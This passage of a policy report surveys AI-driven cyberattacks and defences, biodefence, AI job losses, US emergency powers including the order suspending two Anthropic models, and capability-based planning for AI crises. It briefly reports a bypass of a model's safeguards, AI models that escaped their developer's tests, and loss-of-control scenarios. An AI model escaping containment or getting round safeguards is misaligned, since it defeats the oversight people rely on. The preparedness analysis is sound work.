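- *13 November:* The FBI warned about Artex, the framework then attracting the most attention. In some cases, intruders using it gained privileged access to a network in less than three hours, according to Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm*.
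- *30 November:* The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said it had responded to numerous such incidents at federal agencies, local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. It did not say how many, as MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* notes.
- *5 December:* The FBI said that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted infrastructure, government and law enforcement since at least October, according to Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets*.

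Officials suspect that hackers linked to China used Artex to enter an unclassified CIA system, an FBI database of warrants, and systems at the Agriculture Department. China denies this, and the US government has not publicly confirmed it.

How much worse the problem has become is unclear. A Reuters survey of 16 security companies found that breaches had risen by 30% to 100% in a year, according to ITPro's *Security firms face doubling in incidents thanks to AI*. Some companies were turning clients away. But Sophos and Huntress saw no increase in incidents, and Rapid7 found that minor attacks had increased while severe ones had not. All these companies sell protection and could gain from public alarm, so the three less alarming accounts are more credible.

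Official British counts differ too much to settle the question. Earlier in 2026 the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, said the agency was handling four nationally significant incidents a week, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). The NCSC's annual review in November counted 80 for the year, or about three every two weeks, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. The two figures seem to cover different periods or use different definitions.

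### What good security practice can stop

The NCSC says that established good practice can prevent nearly every attack it has seen. The agents have mostly found old weaknesses, such as default passwords, leaked credentials and badly configured systems. The advice from the NCSC, set out in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, overlaps heavily with CISA's:

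- *Reduce exposure.* List every system that outsiders can reach, and disconnect those that don't need to be online.
- *Repair known flaws.* Start with the most dangerous ones on systems connected to the internet.
- *Limit access.* Require strong authentication and give each account only the permissions it needs, so that one stolen password opens little.
- *Slow down machines.* Cap the number of requests an account can make.
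- *Set traps.* Plant fake credentials that no legitimate user would touch, and raise an alarm when someone uses them.

If the NCSC is right, stopping the present attacks requires many thousands of organisations to do routine work they have put off for years, not a wartime research programme. Horne said British organisations had "got away with doing tech on the cheap" for decades, as quoted in ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*.

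Even defenders who follow good practice have little time to respond. According to MeriTalk, the security company Elastic found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection. Florian Roth, head of research at Nextron Systems, says an alert can arrive in seconds, but deciding to take a working system offline may take an hour. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), Roth recommends removing every feature, account and connection that people do not need, so there is less to defend.

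Automating defence would save time, but it is harder than automating attacks because a defensive agent that crashed a hospital's computers could endanger patients, while an attacker loses little by doing so. David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, therefore thinks defenders may struggle to keep up, according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*.

The NCSC's reassurance also covers only the attacks it has seen so far. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that today's frameworks are easy to detect because they try so many things at once, but that the agency told organisations future ones may be stealthier. AI can also find flaws nobody knew about. In late October, governments and companies rushed to fix two critical flaws that AI had helped to find in a programming language vital to 70% of websites, according to Boston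 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*. Organisations can't patch a flaw before someone discovers it, but limits on access can contain the damage.

Hurried patching can also cause problems, and American officials were investigating outages that widespread patching appeared to have partly caused. The NCSC thinks that finding and patching every flaw by hand will never keep pace with AI, according to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026). The agency wants manufacturers to build technology that rules out whole classes of flaw. Replacing old systems with such technology would take years.

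### What cyber defence costs

Britain has published budgets for several of its measures:

| Measure | Who does the work | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| First phase of Cyber Shield, a five-year programme to automate national cyber defence | The NCSC supplies the platform and data, and industry builds the defensive agents | £60 million |
| A centre to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy | Government | £70 million |
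| Discounts of 75% on a basic security certificate for small firms | Firms apply, and government pays most of the fee | £2.4 million |

Together the three measures cost £132.4 million, or about $180 million. The government also announced a £90 million package earlier in the year, which may include some of the same money. Cyberattacks cost British organisations almost $20 billion a year, so the measures would pay for themselves if they reduced those losses by about 1% for one year.

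The help for small firms would reach few of them. A certificate has cost the smallest businesses about £320, so £2.4 million would cover the discount for at most 10,000 firms. Britain has about 1.4 million businesses with employees. Small firms also need more help than they used to. Skilled hackers once concentrated on valuable targets, but Roth points out that agents are cheap enough for attackers to examine everyone.

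Most of the cost of better security will fall on the organisations that need it. A government can subsidise the work, require it by law or make companies pay for harm caused by insecure products, and none of these options needs a wartime budget. The British government plans to consult on who should be liable for breaches.

Governments may also need their own computing power. In a May letter to the leaders of Congress, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, proposed a dedicated supply of chips, data centres and technical staff, which he compared to the country's emergency oil reserve. A president could then assign chips to cyber defence at once. OpenAI could profit from this, because the government would run companies' models on the chips. But Lehane is right that AI models improve within months, while new data centres take much longer to build. He also cites a report that the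 White House had approved $9 billion (about 0.03% of GDP) to help the spy agencies catch up on AI.

### Biological defence

Most defences against an engineered disease also work against natural ones. The main tasks are to notice an outbreak early, protect people while scientists develop a vaccine, and stop dangerous people from buying the ingredients to make a pathogen.

The Institute for Progress's $80-million-a-year plan for detecting outbreaks relies on samples from wastewater and travellers. Laboratories can read the genetic material in these samples and look for any sequence that keeps becoming more common, even one nobody has seen before. If infections double every four days, finding an outbreak 12 days sooner means finding it at an eighth of the size. Early detection helps only if officials are ready to act on the warning.

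*Protective equipment.* When COVID-19 arrived, the American national stockpile held only about 1% of the 3.5 billion masks that officials thought a severe pandemic would require. Reusable respirators would avoid much of this problem because each can last for months. As a rough example, respirators for 50 million essential workers at $30 each would cost $1.5 billion, plus storage and replacement filters.

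*Screening DNA orders.* Scientists order custom-made DNA from companies for ordinary research. Companies that screen these orders compare each one with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. In a 2024 test, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 of them sent the fragments. Researchers led by Microsoft reported in *Science* in October 2025 that AI could redesign harmful proteins so that screening software often missed them. After an update, the software still missed about 3% of the versions most likely to work.

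Screening costs the government little, but voluntary screening is weak because a dangerous customer can go to a supplier that doesn't screen. A legal requirement for all suppliers, with regular test orders to catch those that fail, would close much of that gap. Suppliers in countries without such a law could still sell without screening.

Larger proposals include new vaccines, treatments and tests. In 2021 the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a group of former American officials, recommended spending $10 billion a year for ten years. That is also about 0.03% of today's GDP, less than a tenth of the Manhattan Project's peak share. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad came once a century, its average cost would be $160 billion a year. The programme would be worthwhile if it reduced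 this cost by a little over 6%. AI would strengthen the case by making such pandemics more likely.

### The economists' statement

On 13 July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, 16 of them Nobel laureates, published a four-sentence statement called "We Must Act Now". They warned that AI might transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time, and might put many people out of work. They asked leaders to build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" needed to steer AI (Associated Press, *Hundreds of economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact*, 2026). The signatories included economists who often disagree, and some AI company executives.

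The statement contains no specific policies. Mordecai Kurz, a Stanford economist who signed it, told *AI & Tech Brief* (Guggenheim, 2026) that it was too weak because it gave governments no principle to follow. In *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, Görgen (2026) objects that its signers ask everyone to act without saying who should pay or giving anyone a specific duty. Its broad wording probably helped the organisers collect signatures. Those signatures are good evidence that prominent economists take the risk seriously, but the statement offers a finance minister almost no guidance.

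### What AI has done to jobs so far

The American labour market was weak but not in crisis in late 2026. Unemployment was 4.0% in November, and employers cut 6,000 more jobs than they added, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026).

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, as Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with roughly 1.7 million layoffs a month nationwide for all reasons. The count may be too high, because blaming AI makes a company look better than admitting that sales are falling. It also misses jobs that companies never advertised because AI could do the work. Goldman estimated that building data centres had meanwhile raised construction employment 319,000 above trend.

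Young people are more likely to suffer when companies advertise fewer jobs. Görgen cites a Stanford study which found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to other workers, while experienced workers in the same occupations kept their jobs. This fits the idea that AI is replacing junior staff. Because the fall is relative to other workers, it does not mean that 16% of these young workers lost their jobs.

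Other studies disagree about the cause. Federal Reserve researchers found about 500,000 fewer programming jobs than earlier trends would have produced in the three years after ChatGPT's launch, but cautioned against treating them all as lost jobs. Another study found that work for programmers and writers began declining in early 2022, months before ChatGPT existed. The Yale Budget Lab found no change in the overall labour market that it could attribute to AI. The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare* describes all three. Together, the studies suggest harm to some young workers, but not yet to the workforce as a whole.

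Job losses may get worse. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate who has long doubted the larger claims about AI, told Guggenheim that AI would definitely be able to do 10% of jobs within ten years, and called the likely disruption "huge". But he thought Amodei was unrealistic to predict that AI would do 40% to 50% of entry-level work within a couple of years. If employers cut a tenth of America's roughly 160 million jobs evenly over ten years, about 130,000 more people a month would lose their jobs, though many would find others. Layoffs would be 8% higher than now. If employers made the same cuts within two years, layoffs would rise by about 40%.

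### Proposals for economic support

OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) suggested several ways to share the gains from AI and support displaced workers. One was a safety net that would automatically add extra benefits when measures of job loss passed a set level and end them when conditions improved. This would cost little if AI did not cause mass unemployment, and workers would not have to wait for Congress to agree on a rescue.

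The trigger for payments would need careful design, because economists often cannot tell whether AI caused a particular layoff. If the trigger were total unemployment, officials would not have to decide, and workers who lose their jobs need the money whatever the cause.

OpenAI also proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a share in AI's growth, and legislators have put forward a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned pool of investments like Norway's. Such a fund would have to be very large to make much difference to households. If the government held 5% of Anthropic at the top valuation of $1.02 trillion and paid out 4% of the holding's value each year, each of the 340 million Americans would receive about $6 a year. Paying everyone $1,000 a year at the same rate would take a fund of $8.5 trillion. A fund might become important if AI companies earned a large part of national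 income, but in its early years it could not support people through a sudden wave of layoffs.

### Is the harm still too small to justify the spending?

Sceptics can point out that unemployment is 4%, no AI-assisted pandemic has happened and known precautions stop most cyberattacks. Emergency spending now might be wasted on harms that never come. Retraining is especially risky, since a government could train people for work that AI takes over next.

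Anton Korinek, an economist who helped organise the statement, replies that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late" (quoted in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now*, 2026). Korinek was on leave at Anthropic at the time, but his argument can be tested against the previous emergency.

In March 2020 Congress approved $2.2 trillion of pandemic relief within weeks, but paying it out was harder. Many states ran unemployment insurance on computers too old to easily set payments at a fixed percentage of each person's wages, so Congress added a flat $600 a week. Some people waited months for payment, and Congress's auditor later estimated that fraudsters took between $100 billion and $135 billion of the unemployment money. Governments can therefore wait until a crisis to approve large payments, but they need to build the payment systems beforehand.

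Power grids also need work in advance, because replacing a large transformer can take years. In December 2025 hackers attacked Poland's energy grid and could have cut off electricity to 500,000 people. European governments blamed Russia's security service. The attack failed and caused little visible harm, so a government that judged the danger only by completed disasters would overlook it.

### Which defences need wartime scale

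None of the preparations requires anything close to wartime spending, but economic support could if AI destroyed jobs faster than people could find new ones. Paying $30,000 a year to eight million displaced workers would cost $240 billion, or 0.8% of GDP, twice the Manhattan Project's peak share. Spending 10% of GDP this way would mean supporting more than 100 million people, nearly two thirds of all American workers.

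A wider rescue would reach that level sooner. The federal government provided about $4.6 trillion for COVID-19 relief, roughly a tenth of combined GDP for 2020 and 2021. Much of it went to businesses, hospitals and households where no one had lost a job. A severe AI shock could bring similar demands, but if AI also made the economy much richer, the government could raise more of the money from the companies that gained.

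| Type of response | Public spending | Legal compulsion | Central direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber defence | Low: millions to billions of dollars a year | Low: security standards | Low: organisations protect their own systems |
| Biological defence before an outbreak | Low: about 0.03% of GDP | Low: compulsory DNA screening | Medium: agencies set goals and firms compete |
| Response to a severe engineered pandemic | Medium or high | Medium or high: control of supplies and perhaps movement | High |
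| Payment systems and a safety net with a trigger | Low until the trigger is met | None beyond ordinary taxes | Medium: Congress sets the rules and states make payments |
| Support during mass unemployment | Medium, possibly high | None beyond ordinary taxes | Medium |

A severe engineered pandemic is the most likely of these cases to need all three elements of a wartime effort. If it killed a much larger share of the people it infected than COVID-19 did, many workers would stay at home, and the government might have to decide which factories ran, who got protective equipment and how food reached cities. A stockpile of respirators could keep enough people at work to make some of those decisions unnecessary.

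## Emergency powers and the danger of their misuse

In a sudden AI crisis, the US government would probably act under powers it already has. Lawmakers created most of them for wars, foreign enemies and natural disasters.

| Law | Who can use it | What they must find | What it permits | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act (1950) | The president, who can delegate to agencies | That an order would promote national defence, with stricter findings for controlling a civilian market | Putting defence orders first, allocating supplies, lending to industry | Most powers on 11 December 2026, unless Congress extends them |
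| National Emergencies Act (1976) | The president | That a national emergency exists, which the Act does not define | Nothing by itself, but it activates powers in other laws | Each emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act, or IEEPA (1977) | The president | An "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad, and a declared emergency | Freezing foreign-owned property and blocking dealings with foreigners | When the emergency ends |
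| Export Control Reform Act (2018) | Mainly the Commerce Department | Depends on the rule, for example that a foreign military intelligence agency might use the item | Requiring a licence to send technology to foreigners | No expiry date |
| State disaster laws | Governors | A disaster, which often includes any "man-made" event that threatens life or property | Often suspending regulations, restricting movement and taking private property | Varies: in Pennsylvania, after 21 days unless the legislature agrees to more |

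### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act is the closest thing the United States still has to the War Production Board's powers. Its main section, *Priority in contracts and orders* in the U.S. Code, lets the president make companies accept defence orders and fill them before any others. The president can also allocate "materials, services, and facilities", and can use either power without a declared emergency.

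To control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president must also find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that meeting defence needs any other way would disrupt the market badly enough to cause hardship. In practice, this test is undemanding. In March 2020 President Trump made the finding for masks, ventilators and other medical supplies in one sentence of an executive order.

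The Act once also included powers to requisition property, set prices and wages, settle labour disputes and control credit, but Congress let these expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Congress has renewed the rest at least 53 times, often for short periods. The latest extension is in a stopgap law that Trump signed on 2 September (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026). The Senate's text for that law moved the Act's expiry from 30 September to 11 December (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026).

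Congress has missed such deadlines before, most recently in October and November 2025. During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new contracts with priority ratings, though existing ones stay in force, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. A 1975 law preserves the president's power to prioritise energy supplies even if the rest of the Act expires. The president could therefore still speed up orders for power stations, but not for AI chips.

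### What a declared AI emergency would change

Senator Sanders called AI a national emergency on 2 December, but this did not change any law. He was asking Congress to act, and told the Senate "I would rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). His bill to ban superintelligence had not advanced since September. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in January, according to Gioino.

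If the president made the declaration, it would have legal force, but the president would have to name the specific laws to be used. More than a hundred powers become available this way, most of them irrelevant to AI. The useful ones include:

- *Reservists.* The president could call up as many as a million military reservists for up to two years, including cyber specialists.
- *Foreign dealings.* If the threat came largely from abroad, IEEPA would let the president freeze the American assets of a foreign company that had stolen a model, and forbid Americans to do business with it.
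- *Faster spending.* The Defense Production Act normally requires the president to notify Congress before making loans that total more than $50 million, and requires an act of Congress for purchases and subsidies above that amount. Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the president can waive the notice for loans in a declared emergency. Trump waived a range of the Act's conditions for medical supplies in 2020.

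An emergency declaration would not provide new money, create a licensing system for AI or give the president a general power to order an American company to stop training a model. A separate law, *Procurement of Ships and Material During War* in the U.S. Code, makes the president's orders for war material compulsory, but only "in time of war". So a declaration would be much more useful to a president facing a foreign attacker than to one who wanted what Sanders wants.

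In 2023 The New Republic's *The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution* proposed that the president declare an emergency and put government-paid directors on the boards of AI companies. The directors would have no vote but could read every internal document about AI development. The obvious obstacle is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, the 1952 case in which the Supreme Court ruled that President Harry Truman could not seize the steel industry without Congress's approval, even during the Korean War. The article argues that its proposal is different because the directors would only collect information and the companies would stay private.

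That is a real difference, but the president would still need a law that allows such appointments, and the National Emergencies Act does not authorize them. The article also suggests that in a true emergency the president could ignore the Supreme Court, as Abraham Lincoln defied its chief justice in 1861, but a president who accepted that argument would face no legal limit.

### How the government took two Anthropic models off the market

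On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Fable was meant for the general public. Mythos was built on the same technology but had fewer restrictions and was meant for specialised uses. Gizmodo reported that the company had less than 90 minutes to comply. It could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it shut off both models for everyone, as Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) confirms.

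The two sides disagree about why this happened. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that an Amazon researcher had found a way around Fable's safeguards and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the government. David Sacks said the technique made Fable usable as a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique had revealed only a few minor flaws, which were already known and which other companies' public models could also find.

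Commerce let selected companies and agencies use Mythos again on 26 June. Four days later it lifted the remaining restrictions (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). According to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*, Anthropic had agreed to look harder for security risks and to tell the government about malicious use of its models. Commerce kept the right to bring the restrictions back.

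The department had used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that it now needs a licence to export something. It had often sent such letters to stop chip sales to China. Using export law to control who may use an AI model was unprecedented, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026).

Whether the government's action was lawful depends on what counts as an export. The rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. But the foreigner has to receive the technology, and someone who asks Fable a question never sees its weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* therefore calls the government's reading of the rules "a considerable stretch".

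The government could reply that a rival can copy a model's abilities through distillation. The same essay points out that people can also reverse-engineer ordinary software, yet the rules do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner inside the country as an export.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government and calls its authority plausible. Some of a model's answers might be controlled technology if they helped someone build hacking tools. But Rozenshtein thinks a ban on all foreign users would be justified only if Anthropic's filters failed to block such answers, and the two sides disputed whether the filters worked. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted existing law covered it.

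The episode shows that the government can take a model away from the public within hours, without a declared emergency, a vote in Congress or any published evidence. It is much less clear that it can stop a company from developing a dangerous model. The order left Anthropic's American staff free to use both models and train new ones. A similar order to OpenAI would not have prevented the July break-in at Hugging Face, because the models escaped from the company's own tests. Such an order might even have locked out foreign employees who could have helped to contain them.

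### Control of computing power without nationalisation

A president might be able to create a single national AGI project without taking over any companies. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the government could use the Defense Production Act to claim so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model, and notes that the result could resemble nationalisation.

Priority access to new chips would not quickly give the government a near-monopoly. As an invented example, suppose that American companies own 10 million AI chips and manufacturers deliver another 10 million over the next year. If the project took 80% of the deliveries, it would finish the year with 8 million chips, while the companies would have 12 million. To get a near-monopoly within months, the government would also have to claim time on existing chips. It could try to do so by requiring cloud companies to fill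 the project's orders for computing services before anyone else's.

A president would find it difficult to pay for this without Congress. Buying half of what the five largest technology companies were building would cost roughly $460 billion a year at their late-2026 rate of investment. The Defense Production Act's fund can carry over only $750 million from one year to the next. A president could avoid much of the expense by reserving chips for a favoured private contractor that paid for them itself, as the War Production Board did with steel. This would also make it easy to reward a political ally.

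Lawyers would dispute several points:

- *Scarcity.* Companies could argue that chips are not scarce enough to meet the Act's test for controlling a civilian market. Hastings-Woodhouse quotes broader-sounding words about controlling supplies "in the marketplace", but these come from the Act's provision on energy, which has its own conditions.
- *Materials and services.* The test applies to the distribution of "any material". The government might say that computing time is a service and so escapes it. Companies would answer that this makes the limit meaningless, since control of the service amounts to control of the chips.
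- *Seizure.* The government would say that it was buying computing time and leaving ownership alone. Companies would cite the steel case and point out that Congress deliberately gave up the power to requisition property in 1953.
- *Scale.* The Supreme Court expects Congress to speak clearly before a president makes decisions of vast economic importance. In February 2026 it ruled that IEEPA did not authorise Trump's tariffs, and a law from 1950 says nothing about AI.

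These arguments could take too long to matter. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman less than eight weeks after he seized the steel mills, which was fast for a court but might be slow in a race to AGI. A judge could also suspend the order immediately and leave the project without computers. The Act also clearly exempts employment contracts, so researchers might quit even if the government got the chips.

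### The case against emergency powers

*Emergency powers outlast emergencies.* President Carter declared an emergency over Iran in 1979, and every president since has renewed it. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act* that a law for mobilising industry in wartime has become a general tool for subsidising favoured industries. Biden used it for clean energy and Trump for natural gas. Congress could have stopped this by refusing to renew the law, but members who dislike one use of a power may still want to keep it for the next crisis.

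Emergency powers over AI are more dangerous than the ones Americans are used to because they concentrate control of a powerful technology. A president who takes control of the supply of masks cannot use them to stay in office, but a president with sole use of the most capable AI might be able to do so.

The Anthropic order also raised suspicions of favouritism. In February the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute about using AI for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. The government lifted the order after 18 days, which counts against the idea that it simply wanted to punish Anthropic. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive*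 points out that a private order leaves the industry and the public unable to judge the threat.

A power like this also affects companies that never receive an order. In the same month, officials asked OpenAI to limit early access to GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners. OpenAI's executives had seen what happened to Anthropic, so they had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion.

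*Officials may use emergency powers incompetently.* The Commerce letter cited a rule about military intelligence agencies in a few countries, including China and Russia, but applied to every foreigner. It did not mention the cybersecurity problem that had prompted it. The R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, argues that export controls work only where officials can watch physical goods pass through a few points, which they cannot do with software. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, worries that hurried decisions will become established rules without debate.

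Officials can also do harm by holding back. Early in the pandemic, some members of Congress urged Trump to use the Defense Production Act sooner. The danger of incompetence is therefore a weak reason to deny officials emergency powers altogether, though it is a reason to give them better information and narrower powers.

### Cato's proposals

In October 2026 the Cato Institute turned to state governors, whose disaster laws could give them sweeping powers over AI. Public fear makes this more likely. Cato cites a poll in which 17% of Americans thought advanced AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, and another 46% thought it at least moderately likely. Its proposals include three limits:

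1. *An objective trigger.* A governor would need verifiable findings before declaring an AI emergency. These might come from a technical body independent of the company involved, and might concern a specific kind of incident, such as AI disrupting the power grid.
2. *Approval by the legislature.* A declaration would end after a short period, such as 14 days, unless legislators voted for it.
3. *Limits on duration and scope.* Each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence. The law would list the powers available in an AI emergency and leave out the most extreme, such as commandeering property.

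Cato's examples come from the COVID-19 pandemic. The Michigan Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely. Pennsylvania's voters approved the state's 21-day limit in 2021, and legislators in Kentucky and Ohio passed their own limits. All this happened after governors had used the powers, when people judged the limits by what they thought of lockdowns. Nobody yet knows which party would gain from limits on emergency powers over AI, so agreement should be easier now.

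The weakest part of the plan is the independent finding. If agents were spreading across hospital computers, a governor could not wait eleven weeks for a study, as long as METR's at Anthropic took. Cato says its reforms would not stop a governor from responding in the first hours, but legislators would have to write that explicitly into the law. Governors' powers are also limited, because the data centre causing the trouble may be in another state.

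### Why limits belong in the preparations

Clear legal limits on emergency powers restrain the government, but they can also help it prepare. An official who knows exactly what the law allows can act without first asking lawyers to stretch a rule about military intelligence. A company that knows what orders to expect can practise carrying them out, and judges are less likely to block an order that Congress has clearly authorised.

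Such a law might have helped both sides of the Anthropic dispute. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set standards if the federal government is going to switch models on and off.

A federal law would need at least these safeguards:

- *A stated trigger.* Independent experts confirm a specific danger. Officials may act first when lives are at immediate risk, but the order ends after 72 hours without that confirmation.
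- *A short list of powers.* The government may order a company to stop running or training a named model, disconnect computers and preserve records. It may not take ownership or suspend unrelated laws.
- *Equal treatment.* The same evidence leads to the same order, whichever company made the model.
- *Written reasons.* The government publishes them within days and gives any secret evidence to Congress.
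- *Quick appeals.* A judge with access to the secret evidence hears the company's objections within a few days.
- *Automatic expiry.* The order ends after 14 days unless Congress votes to continue it.
- *No private use.* Officials may not use a model or computing power they have restricted for politics, surveillance or the benefit of a rival company, and auditors check the records afterwards.

A president determined to break the law could ignore these limits, and a law that makes emergency orders easier to issue may also make them more common. But the limits would still give officials, companies and judges a clear reason to refuse an illegal order.

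Under such a law, government testers could have tried the Fable technique themselves before the 72 hours ran out. If the technique was as dangerous as Sacks said, they could have justified suspending the model for Americans as well as foreigners, since an American criminal could use the technique too. If Anthropic was right, its customers would have had the model back by 15 June instead of in July.

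## What a government must be able to do in an AI crisis

An emergency order is useful only if officials learn of the emergency in time and know what to order. Preparedness means having the necessary information, powers, plans and trained people before a crisis begins, and a government can find out whether it has them only by testing. Although nobody can say how likely an AI model is to escape from its developer next year, a government can test whether a duty officer who hears of an escape at 3 a.m. on a Sunday can reach the right person at a cloud computing company within an hour.

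### How Britain prepared for the wrong pandemic

Governments usually plan for disasters by ranking them. Officials estimate how likely each one is and how much harm it would do, then prepare mainly for those at the top of the list.

From 2008 to 2020, a flu pandemic topped Britain's list of risks, and the government stockpiled flu drugs. According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, those drugs were useless against COVID-19, and planners had not allowed for a disease that people without symptoms could spread. In March 2020, health officials stopped tracing most infected people's contacts because they had too few tests and staff.

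The forecast was reasonable, since a respiratory virus did cause a pandemic. The mistake was to prepare so narrowly for one disease, when the ability to test and trace very large numbers of people would have helped against many others.

Ranking works even less well for AI because experts disagree widely about the risks. Britain's assessment also leaves out new risks more than two years away, and any that officials expect less than once in 100,000 years.

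Armed forces often use a different method, capability-based planning. Planners imagine many crises, work out what the government would have to do in each, and build the abilities that are useful in the most cases. The choice of crises can still distort the result. When American homeland security officials used this method in the 2000s, 12 of their 15 scenarios involved terrorism, so their list of abilities leaned towards terrorism too.

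### Capability-based planning for AI

In August 2026 Isaak Mengesha and four colleagues at Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce adapted the method to AI. It has six steps:

1. *Choose the dangers.* Mengesha and colleagues chose four: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks.
2. *Vary the scenarios.* They describe each danger with three yes-or-no features, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, and look for a scenario to fit each. For loss of control, the features are whether a few organisations or many have the AI, whether the harm is tangible, and whether the AI has improved itself.
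3. *List the capabilities.* Each one is a function applied to a target, such as "contain" applied to "computing power". The full list has 65.
4. *Apply three gates.* For each capability in each scenario, a rater answers yes or no to three questions. Is it *applicable*, meaning that the scenario creates a need for it? Is it *deployable*, meaning that a competent government could improvise it in time? Is it *necessary*, meaning that the response would fail without it?
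5. *Rate it on two scales.* *Effectiveness* (*E*) runs from 1, which makes no noticeable difference, to 3, which changes the course of the crisis. *Externalities* (*X*) runs from 1, which costs only money and effort, to 3, which does severe harm to others.
6. *Apply a decision rule.* The rule reflects what the government cares about most, and determines which scenarios count in a capability's favour.

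Eight scenarios for each of four dangers would make 32, but the paper gives the total as 28 in one place and 29 in another. It compares five rules:

| Rule | A scenario counts if the capability |
|---|---|
| No-regret | is applicable, helps (*E* ≥ 2) and does no severe harm (*X* ≤ 2) |
| Decisive-only | changes the course of the crisis (*E* = 3) and does no severe harm (*X* ≤ 2) |
| Do-no-harm | helps (*E* ≥ 2) and costs only money and effort (*X* = 1) |
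| Load-bearing | helps (*E* ≥ 2) and has no substitute |
| Worst-case | helps (*E* ≥ 2) and has no substitute, in a scenario that threatens humanity's survival |

The no-regret score of a capability *c* is the number of scenarios *s* that pass the first rule. If *A* = 1 means "applicable", the score is:

*R*(*c*) = |{*s* : *A* = 1 and *E* ≥ 2 and *X* ≤ 2}|

The vertical bars mean "the number of scenarios in this set".

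An invented example shows how the choice of rule matters. Suppose that planners consider cutting off an AI's access to rented computers in four scenarios:

- A model escapes to one cloud company. Cutting it off ends the crisis at little cost (*E* = 3, *X* = 1), so this scenario counts.
- Criminals run an open-weight model on their own machines. Cutting off rented computers barely hinders them (*E* = 1).
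- A faulty AI schedules treatment in hospitals. Cutting it off stops the errors but does patients lasting harm (*E* = 3, *X* = 3).
- A general misuses the army's own AI, which does not run on rented computers, so the capability is not applicable.

The cut-off has a no-regret score of 1. Getting the relevant agencies and companies into a meeting within an hour might help a little in all four scenarios (*E* = 2, *X* = 1), so it scores 4. Under the decisive-only rule, the cut-off ranks higher because it still scores 1 and the meeting scores 0.

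### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues found the same pattern when they tried the method on 13 of the 65 capabilities. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under most of the rules, because coordination is useful in almost any crisis. But coordination rarely ends a crisis, and under the decisive-only rule, mobilising institutions counted in just 4% of the 28 scenarios (about one). Containing an AI system already in use came first under that rule, with 32% (about nine).

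Loss of control was the hardest danger to handle. In some of its scenarios, raters judged 12 of the 13 capabilities indispensable, meaning that a government lacking any one of them would fail. Even a government with all 12 could easily fail. If each worked 90% of the time and failures were unrelated, all 12 would work together only 28% of the time. If each worked 99% of the time, that figure would rise to 89%. Such a government would gain more from making every capability reliable than from perfecting a few.

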